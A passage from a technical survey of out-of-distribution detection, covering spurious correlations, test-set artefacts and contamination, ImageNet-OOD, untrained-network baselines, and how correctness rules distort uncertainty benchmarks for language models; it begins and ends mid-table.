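| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 91.8 | 57.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 91.1 | 54.5 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
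| SPROD | 98.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

On Waterbirds with a 90% correlation, both SPROD and the nearest-neighbour score detect nearly all of the spurious OOD images that Ming and colleagues found difficult, so these images are not inherently hard to detect. Pretrained features seem to encode clearly whether a picture contains a bird, and fine-tuning on Waterbirds can weaken that signal. Zohrabi and colleagues tested this and found that fine-tuning generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. Raising the correlation from 50% to 90% hurt output-based scores more than feature-based ones.

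Another ablation kept SPROD's features and prototypes and changed only the scoring formula. Turning the distances into probabilities with a softmax made detection much worse on the two-class datasets. With one prototype per class, the softmax uses only the difference between the two distances. An ID image at distances of 0.3 and 0.9 and an OOD image at 1.0 and 1.6 both get a confidence of 0.65, even though the OOD image is much further from both prototypes.

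Newer networks reduced the difficulty but did not remove it. MSP's average AUROC over the five datasets was 61.9% with the ResNet-50 and 72.0% with a ConvNeXt, the best of ten pretrained networks for MSP. SPROD's highest average was 90.1%, with a Swin transformer.

### Some planted features are too hard to learn

Planted features differ in how easy they are to learn, as well as in strength. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested how much this ease of learning matters. They stacked two small pictures into one image, such as a handwritten digit above a piece of clothing. The task was to classify the lower picture, but in training the upper one predicted the label perfectly. They then blanked out the upper picture and measured accuracy.

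When the upper picture was a digit and the lower one a garment, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 51%, about chance. With photographs of planes and cars on top, which are harder to tell apart than the garments, accuracy stayed at 99%. Both features correlated perfectly with the label, but the network relied only on the easier one. With a white patch above handwritten digits, both of which are easy, accuracy averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs, so which feature the network used seemed to depend on the seed. All three results fit Shen and colleagues' account of learning speed, in which the network may never learn the slower feature.

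In one experiment, Murali and colleagues measured uncertainty on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters in ten classes. They added a white patch whose position indicated the class. An ensemble of linear models had a mean entropy of 0.107 on images with the patch and 1.04 on images without it.

The researchers trained separate ensembles on the two versions of the data, so the higher entropy mainly shows that the characters are harder to classify than the patch, not that an ensemble becomes less certain when its usual cue is missing. A deletion test would keep the ensemble trained with the patch and remove the patch from the test images. Murali and colleagues did this for accuracy with a larger network, which classified about 8% of the original characters correctly, slightly below chance. They don't report the network's confidence on those images, which would have shown whether the uncertainty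 estimate gives any warning of the errors.

### Ensembles and a background that always gives the answer

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, varied how easy the spurious feature is to learn while keeping its correlation with the label at 100%. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of $N$ photographs, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64. With $N = 1$, a network can solve the task by recognising ten backgrounds, and with $N = 64$ it would have to learn 640. At test time he shuffled the sets of backgrounds among the digits, so following the background usually gives a wrong answer.

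Ensembles of eight small networks helped most at intermediate values of $N$. At $N = 8$, accuracy on the shuffled images rose from 71.3% for one network to 88.4% for the ensemble, a gain of 17.1 points (95% interval 8.4 to 26.8). At $N = 4$ it rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%, and at $N = 32$ a single network was already above 91%. Averaging can correct a reliance on the background only if some members don't share it. With very few backgrounds, nearly every answer matched the background, so the members rarely disagreed and averaging could correct little.

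Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of answers that name the digit the background belonged to in training. At $N = 8$, it fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so some images must have kept a background from their own digit. A random shuffle of ten sets leaves one in place on average. A perfect classifier that ignored the background would then have a follow rate of about 10%, so the ensemble came closer to ignoring the background than its 16.3% rate suggests.

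The benefit of ensembling depended strongly on the loss function. These networks minimised the squared error, while most classifiers use cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, accuracy at $N = 8$ was 33.1 points lower for a single network and 51.1 points lower for the ensemble, so both scored about 38% and the ensemble gained nothing. Its largest gain with cross-entropy at any $N$ was 5.3 points.

Hidayat measured accuracy but not uncertainty. If all the ensemble's members rely on the same background, they will probably agree, and the ensemble will be confident and wrong. Its disagreement would then be useless as a warning. Recording the entropy in the same experiment would test this.

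### Do planted correlations resemble natural ones?

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers learned shortcuts from four of the five correlations planted in sound recordings. Natural features may be harder to learn than typical planted ones. Murali and colleagues studied chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A small convolutional network could hardly detect the drains (AUROC 0.58), so an ensemble of such networks missed this cue, whereas even linear models had picked up the planted white patch.

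A larger network does seem to use the drains. Its AUROC for separating patients with pneumothorax from healthy ones was 0.94 when the pneumothorax patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as having more visible disease, so this comparison is less clean than a planted experiment, where researchers can change the feature while keeping the patient the same.

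The results of Zohrabi and colleagues show the risk of choosing a method on planted data alone. The Mahalanobis score beats MSP by 28 points on Waterbirds and 53 on UrbanCars, which consist of pasted composites, but MSP wins by 17 points on Animals MetaCoCo and 25 on Spurious ImageNet, which use real photographs. The composite datasets also have only two classes each, while the other two have 24 and 100, and Zohrabi and colleagues suspect that this matters. CelebA helps separate the two explanations because it has two classes but uses real photographs. The Mahalanobis score leads there by 12 points, and no method exceeds 62%. The number of classes may therefore explain which kind of score wins, but it can't explain why spurious OOD images are so much easier to detect in the composites than in CelebA.

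Studies outside image classification have found results similar to those of the planted image experiments. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark in which classifiers learn sounds from one or five examples, accuracy fell as the background sounds became more misleading. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varies the strength of spurious correlations in the training data of language models. In its experiments, these correlations caused confident, consistent errors. Detectors based on confidence, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's internal activity failed to catch them.

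A useful compromise is to take a natural feature and vary only its frequency. In CelebA, for example, gender is already part of the photograph, and researchers control the correlation by choosing which images to include. Zhang and Ranganath varied the correlation between gender and blond hair from 0.5 to 0.9, a much wider range than the original comparison of 0.7 with 0.8, and MSP became worse at detecting spurious OOD images as the correlation grew. This is better evidence than the original experiments provide that the effect extends beyond pasted backgrounds, though selecting images also changes the size of the minority groups.

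## Changing the test images and testing untrained networks

Changing the test images takes less compute than most ablations because nothing needs retraining. The network and the confidence score stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the images. But unlike in UIMNET, the OOD images often come from another dataset, and a detector can pick up differences between the datasets that are unrelated to new classes.

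### Artefacts from cropping and resizing

Some early OOD test images differed from the CIFAR images by accident. In 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced OOD test sets for CIFAR networks, made by cropping or shrinking larger photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. Many later papers reused the files. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reports that every image in the cropped sets had a black frame two pixels wide. Removing the frame changed the results of several detectors, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis score.

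The resized sets had a different fault. According to *CSI* (2020), they contained artificial noise from a broken image operation. That paper's replacement sets look more natural, and simple image statistics don't detect them. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes an ablation that resized the same LSUN scenes with several methods. Detection scores varied widely between the versions, although the networks were the same.

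### Familiar objects in the OOD images

A second problem is that OOD test sets can contain objects from the training classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Ignoring unclear cases, it found ID objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other images, an ID object appears in the background.

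Such images penalise a network for correct predictions. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, but the evaluation counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the evaluation counted as correctly rejecting the image.

The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. If a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images is really ID, and the detector accepts a share $t$ of these and a share $f$ of the true OOD images, then

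$$\text{measured FPR95} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f.$$

With $c = 0.595$ and $t = 0.95$, even a perfect detector has a measured FPR95 of 56.5% on Places. Contamination also reduces the measured differences between detectors. If two detectors have the same $t$, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 4. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned the Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, so the gap between them widened.

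They also built a new test set, NINCO, from 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image for ID objects, which fixes the contamination. Most of the classes come from Species, whose photographs come from the nature website iNaturalist, so NINCO may still differ from ImageNet in how people took and selected the photographs.

### How researchers chose the images for ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove both problems by taking their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The two share a collection process, so the photographs should look similar. The classes also share a hierarchy, WordNet, which links broader and narrower terms. Yang and colleagues excluded four kinds of class:

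- **Broader and narrower terms for ID classes.** "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes the ID class "ice cream".
- **Organisms.** WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories, so it doesn't record that cattle are herbivores, for example. Avoiding such gaps meant excluding this whole branch.
- **Classes covered by a broader category the network may have learned.** A network trained only on dogs and vehicles might really separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is OOD.
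- **Classes that look the same as an ID class.** Few people can tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

The last exclusion required manual work. Checking the remaining 5,074 classes against all 1,000 ID classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues compared only classes with the same direct parent in WordNet, which left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another six reviewing images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes, mainly tools, household objects and food.

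However, because ImageNet-OOD excludes organisms, it has almost no animal classes, while ImageNet-1K has hundreds. This is the reverse of the imbalance in UIMNET and gives detectors a similar shortcut.

### Most leads over MSP shrink

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-Logit is the network's largest output before the softmax. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the directions common in training. ASH-B simplifies the features before computing a score. The table gives average AUROC in percent for new-class detection. The ID images in the last column are from ImageNet-R, which has drawings, toys and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes.

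| Score | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

On OpenImage-O, Max-Logit beats MSP by 3.3 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit's lead shrinks to 0.7 points and ViM only ties with MSP. ASH-B goes from 5.5 points ahead of MSP to 0.3 behind. A score based on cosine similarity has the largest lead on ImageNet-OOD, at 0.9 points, although it led by only 1.2 on OpenImage-O.

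Yang and colleagues attribute the lost leads to covariate shift in OpenImage-O. Support for this comes from the images on which the scores disagree most. ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, ASH-B tends to flag pictures with text, and OpenImage-O seems to have more of both. But the two test sets also have different classes, which could explain some of the change. A cleaner ablation would collect photographs of the same unseen classes from both sources.

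The finding may also depend on the networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score and ViM clearly beat MSP on NINCO with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. That network would be a poor choice for checking the result on ImageNet-OOD, because its pretraining data include that dataset's OOD classes.

### A drawing of a known class or a photograph of an unknown one

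All six scores in the table have an AUROC below 50% when the ID images are from ImageNet-R, so they are more likely to flag a drawing of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP has the highest AUROC and ViM has the lowest.

This comparison alone can't show a special sensitivity to covariate shift, since the drawings may just be less like the training images overall. Yang and colleagues controlled for this by measuring each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by this distance and fitted

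$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

separately for the two datasets. For the energy score, the 95% interval for $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM and ReAct, a score that caps unusually large features, also had separate intervals, while MSP's overlapped. The control is only as good as the distance measure, but it makes greater overall dissimilarity a less likely explanation.

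A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the same sensitivity. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and all four scores ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After a simple zoom, the network still gave the right answer with 98% confidence:

| Score | Share of ImageNet-OOD images ranked below the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
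| ReAct | 61.4% |

This is one photograph chosen as an illustration, and averages over whole datasets are better evidence of the practical effect. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, MSP also rejects 41.9% of the ImageNet-R images that the network classifies correctly, and ViM rejects 68.8%. On ordinary ImageNet images, the figures are 18% for MSP and 22.2% for ViM.

This is still difficult for newer detectors. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test in which the ID images are drawings, sketches and other unusual versions of known classes, while the OOD images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most of the detectors tested had AUROCs between 50% and 70%. The paper's own method, which checks whether the parts of an object fit together, reached about 80%.

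Whether sensitivity to appearance is a fault depends on the application. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counts real artefacts, such as ink marks on medical images, as OOD. Under that definition, a detector should flag an image with an ink mark even if the disease it shows is familiar.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images, which a failing camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis score classified all of them as ID, while MSP rejected them all. With the pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score rejected them all.

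### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues then applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had not been trained, so no image was in or out of their training distribution. Yang and colleagues therefore expected an AUROC of about 0.5 on every test set.

With untrained networks, the detectors scored AUROCs of roughly 0.5, or chance, on ImageNet-OOD. But they flagged strongly blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD, with AUROCs above 0.5, and rated noisy photographs as more ID than clean ones, with AUROCs below 0.5. They also tended to rate ImageNet-R images as ID. Untrained DenseNets and Wide ResNets gave similar results, except for ViM on the DenseNets.

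One probable reason, at least for scores based on the network's outputs, is that even random filters respond more strongly to some images. If a filter's weights $w$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, its average squared response to a patch of pixels $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w^\top x)^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 \|x\|^2.$$

Adding independent noise to an image raises its squared norm $\|x\|^2$ on average, and blurring lowers it. Images with a larger norm tend to produce stronger responses in the network and therefore larger logits, which raise confidence just as a lower softmax temperature does. Drawings on white paper may also get high scores this way, because standard preprocessing turns white into a large pixel value.

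The experiment shows that the architecture and simple image statistics are enough to move the AUROC away from 0.5, without any learned knowledge of the classes. However, 0.5 is a hard standard for an untrained network to meet, because almost any function of the pixels will give different values to blurred and sharp images.

The experiment also cannot show what a trained network relies on, because training changes the filters and may even reverse the effect. Trained networks gave corrupted photographs as a group lower scores than ImageNet-OOD images, whereas the untrained networks gave noisy photographs high scores. Repeating the test at several points during training would show how long the initial bias lasts.

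Untrained networks may be more useful for checking test sets than for checking detectors. The result near 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD is evidence that its images resemble those in ImageNet-1K in the simple properties that random filters pick up. Running the same networks on OpenImage-O and NINCO would test whether those sets differ more from ImageNet-1K, as Yang and colleagues assume in explaining the lost leads.

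### Why Max-Logit wins at one task and loses at the other

On ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at new-class detection but lost by 2.8 at failure detection, with an AUROC of 84.1% against 86.9%. MSP also had the highest AUROC for failure detection in the other four comparisons, in line with the larger study by Jaeger and colleagues. The two tasks use the same images and differ only in how a detector should treat misclassified ID images, which it should accept in new-class detection but flag in failure detection.

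Yang and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the ID images into correct and incorrect answers. Each figure is the AUROC in percent for one pair of groups, with the first group as the positives:

| Groups | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID vs OOD | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Misclassified ID vs OOD | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Correct ID vs misclassified ID | 86.4 | 77.7 |

Call these three values $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. With accuracy $a$, and with $w$ as the share of misclassified ID images among all the images a failure detector should flag,

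$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new class}} = a A_1 + (1-a)A_2, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{failure}} = (1-w)A_1 + wA_3.$$

If the network is 76% accurate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it makes 12,000 mistakes, and adding the 31,807 OOD images gives $w = 0.27$. The formulas then give 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for Max-Logit at new-class detection, and 86.8% for MSP and 83.9% for Max-Logit at failure detection, close to the averages over the 13 networks.

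Max-Logit is slightly worse than MSP at separating correctly classified images from OOD images. Its advantage at new-class detection comes entirely from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images, which a failure detector needs to flag.

A likely reason is that many mistakes involve two plausible classes. Suppose a known object has logits of 9, 9 and 0, and an unknown one has 4, 1 and 0. MSP is 0.50 for the known object and 0.94 for the unknown one, so it ranks them in the wrong order for new-class detection. Max-Logit gives them 9 and 4, which is the right order, but it then accepts the known object even though the network has an even chance of misclassifying it.

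MSP's lead at failure detection also depends on how many OOD images researchers include. The lead is 8.7 points with none ($w = 1$) and approaches 0.6 points as the number of OOD images grows.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no change of score or test set will fix the underlying problem. A classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label is right, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that an input came from a different distribution. The odds of that are

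$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

which depends on what the OOD data look like. ID training data give no information about that.

This is a problem even for a perfect model of the ID data. In Li and colleagues' example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also gives low scores to ID values far below zero. Ranking smaller values as more ID gives 0.921, but choosing this ranking requires knowing that the OOD values are larger.

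Both kinds of score failed in their experiments. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but the Mahalanobis score barely separated dogs from the training classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had learned too little about what distinguishes dogs from cats. Like spurious OOD images, the dog images had features the network associated with a known class.

Uncertainty fails in the opposite way on ImageNet photographs that contain several classes. These photographs are ID, but the network's uncertainty is rightly high because more than one label fits. Uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

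Another, weaker example comes from Li and colleagues. They found that uncertainty scores performed near chance on the "striped" class from Textures, and they treat the network's confidence there as a mistake. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that images in this class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so confidence on those images is correct.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features to estimate how well any feature-based score could perform. They call its remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better. They also used OOD data to choose the most useful feature directions for the Mahalanobis score, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no single choice worked for all three.

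### Larger models, more data and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues also tested whether common improvements solve the problem, and found that scale helps considerably. On ImageNet-OOD, replacing a ResNet-50 with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images, lowered FPR95 from 77.4% to 56.2% for MSP and from 80.4% to 44.8% for Max-Logit. But the linear classifier's error for the large model was still above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse than that classifier. Over 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP's average FPR95 was 66.5%, although contamination in Textures inflates this figure somewhat.

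The result was similar for language. A BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own data. On SNLI, a similar task built from image captions, its FPR95 was at least 95% for all four uncertainty scores. These OOD inputs have labels the model was trained on, so accepting them may be appropriate if the model still classifies them correctly.

Li and colleagues' evidence about ensembles is indirect. They argue that model-related uncertainty, which ensembles measure by how much their members disagree, disappears as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer, which represents uncertainty about the layer's weights as a distribution. With more training data, that distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a single model.

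They didn't measure a deep ensemble, and the argument may not apply to one. Unlimited ID data would determine what the networks predict on ID inputs, but separately trained networks could still disagree on other inputs. The last-layer test rules out much of this disagreement because every version shares the same features. A direct test would train ensembles on increasing amounts of ID data and measure their disagreement and AUROC on the same OOD images.

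Outlier exposure gives the network some OOD examples during training. For an outlier $x'$, the target is the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[\ell(f(x'),u)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. Training the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images also lowered its accuracy on unusual versions of known classes by more than 10%, averaged over three seeds.

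Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar limitation. When Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", it classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

### Leaks and label errors in newer tests

Some apparent failures come from how the test was built. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents. The memos that were supposed to be OOD were in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

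He proposes suspecting such a leak when a classifier with OOD labels separates the class almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.95) but the best detector without labels scores below 0.65. This rule detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair but has no leak. Such leaks therefore seem rare in standard benchmarks that take their OOD images from another dataset.

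Balachandran presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, since changing the protocol can fix a leak. His clean experiments also support their main point, because classifiers trained with OOD labels usually did better than detectors without them. The gap was often small, at 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most similar classes, but it reached 0.287 in the hardest case. How much a detector suffers from lacking information about OOD data therefore depends on the setting, from almost not at all to severely.

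The newer *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) matches the source of the images more closely than ImageNet-OOD does, because it takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. The original annotators had mislabelled some objects in that set. One photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish that isn't an ImageNet class. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators checked each of these, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 655 as OOD.

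Rozumnyi and colleagues then ran 21 detectors on several test sets with one strong network, EVA02-L. The table shows the best FPR95 that any detector achieved on each:

| OOD test set | Images | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned samples from 11 older sets | 2,715 | 12.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The small size of the new set can't explain the difference, since its standard error is below 2 points. Removing covariate shift may explain some of it, but the images are also unusually hard. Human annotators had mislabelled every one, and 55% show a close relative of the class they were originally labelled as. ImageNet's training images came from a similar process and probably contain similar errors, which would teach a network to accept these objects. The result for ImageNet-OOD may also be too favourable, because EVA02-L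 was trained on ImageNet-21K.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' last ablation changed only the information about possible OOD classes. They used eight models that compare images with text, and scored each image by how well it matched the ImageNet class names relative to a list of other names. The average FPR95 was 74.6% with a general list from WordNet, 58.6% with names a language model suggested as close relatives of each ImageNet class, and 13.8% with the correct names of the OOD objects. The image features were the same each time, so most of the errors came from not knowing which unfamiliar objects to look for.

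## Changing how answers are scored in language-model benchmarks

An image classifier's answer is correct if it matches the label. Language models usually answer in free text, so a benchmark needs a rule to decide, for example, whether "The capital of France is Paris" agrees with the reference answer "Paris". These rules misjudge some answers, and if an uncertainty score happens to predict those mistakes, the benchmark overstates how good the score is.

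### How the benchmarks work

The model answers a question, and a method computes an uncertainty score for the answer. A correctness rule then accepts or rejects the answer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen rejected answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Researchers often call the wrong answers hallucinations and the scores hallucination detectors.

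A simple score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. For an answer of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question $x$, this is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \hat p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x).$$

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens, and is 1.11 for both.

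Sampling-based scores measure how much a model's answers disagree when it answers the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. For verbalized confidence, the model outputs its confidence as a number. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

Many correctness rules count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. If it has $s$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the usual version of the score is

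$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

Researchers accept an answer if its word-overlap score with the reference answer exceeds a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails at both thresholds. If the reference is "1984 Summer Olympics", the wrong answer "1988 Summer Olympics" scores 0.67 and passes. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most reference answers in common datasets have only one or two words. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails at a threshold of 0.3, even if it is right.

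### The same answers under seven rules

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of rule matters. Four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD in "a single brief but complete sentence". The researchers computed eight uncertainty scores and evaluated them under seven correctness rules:

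| Rule | What it compares | Depends on answer length? |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | Yes |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | Yes |
| SQuAD F1 | Shared words, in any order | Yes |
| BERTScore | Numerical representations of each token | Yes |
| SentenceBERT | Numerical representations of the whole text | Yes |
| AlignScore | Consistency, according to a model trained to check it | No |
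| Prompted judge | Meaning, according to Qwen2.5-72B | No |

They also collected human labels for 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, with four annotators per answer. AlignScore and the prompted judge agreed best with the annotators, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the answer contains all the words of the reference. This version ignores answer length, but a model could score well on it by listing many guesses.

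The other rules were very sensitive to their thresholds. Some common thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label, and the best one varied with the dataset and how wordy the answers were.

Changing the rule also changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores, especially sequence probability, perplexity and probes. Santilli and colleagues included two baselines that only count the answer's tokens or characters. These were competitive with the real methods under the word-overlap and embedding rules but ranked last under the two judges. The three rules closest to the human labels produced fairly similar rankings, which is some evidence that those rankings are meaningful.

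### Why a shared bias distorts AUROC

Santilli and colleagues explain the changes in ranking with a short derivation. The measured AUROC, $\widehat{A}$, compares an accepted answer with a rejected one. Either label may be a mistake, so there are four kinds of pairs. Let $u$ be the share of accepted answers that are really right and $v$ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Let $q_{ab}$ be the chance that the accepted answer has the lower uncertainty, where $a$ is 1 if the accepted answer is really right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the same for the rejected answer. Then

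$$\widehat{A} = uv\,q_{10} + u(1-v)\,q_{11} + (1-u)v\,q_{00} + (1-u)(1-v)\,q_{01}.$$

Suppose first that the rule's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score once the truth is known. Then $q_{10}$ is the true AUROC, $A$, and $q_{01}$ is $1-A$. When both answers are right, or both wrong, the chance is 0.5. The sum simplifies to

$$\widehat{A} - \tfrac12 = (u+v-1)\left(A - \tfrac12\right).$$

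Every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as $u+v>1$. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate "unbiased" in their main text, but their derivation shows that it preserves only the ranking.

Ielanskyi and colleagues state that flipping each label with probability $p$ multiplies the distance from 0.5 by $1-2p$. This is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90% of the answers are right, flipping 10% of the labels at random shrinks the distance to 49% of its original size, instead of the 80% given by the formula, because half of the answers labeled wrong are actually right.

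If the rule's mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as length, the values of $q_{ab}$ change as well. A rule that wrongly rejects long answers and wrongly accepts short ones favours any score that rises with length. Santilli and colleagues conclude that such a score's measured AUROC exceeds its true AUROC. But their inequality shows only that the measured AUROC exceeds the value it would have if the mistakes were unrelated to the score, and that value may be well below the true AUROC.

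For example, take 100 long and 100 short answers, half of each really wrong. The rule rejects 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones:

| Answers | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 short | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

A score that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.50. But 70% of the rejected answers are long and 70% of the accepted ones are short, so its measured AUROC is

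$$0.7 \times 0.7 + \tfrac12(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.70.$$

A useful score that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of only $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, because $u$ and $v$ are both 0.8 here. The useless score therefore ranks above the useful one, even though the rule labels 80% of the answers correctly.

### Hallucination detectors under a different rule

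Replacing the correctness rule while keeping the answers and uncertainty scores tests whether a result depends on the old rule's mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports such a test with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, replacing ROUGE-L with the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini. These are average AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, without example answers in the prompt:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
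|---|---|---|---|---|
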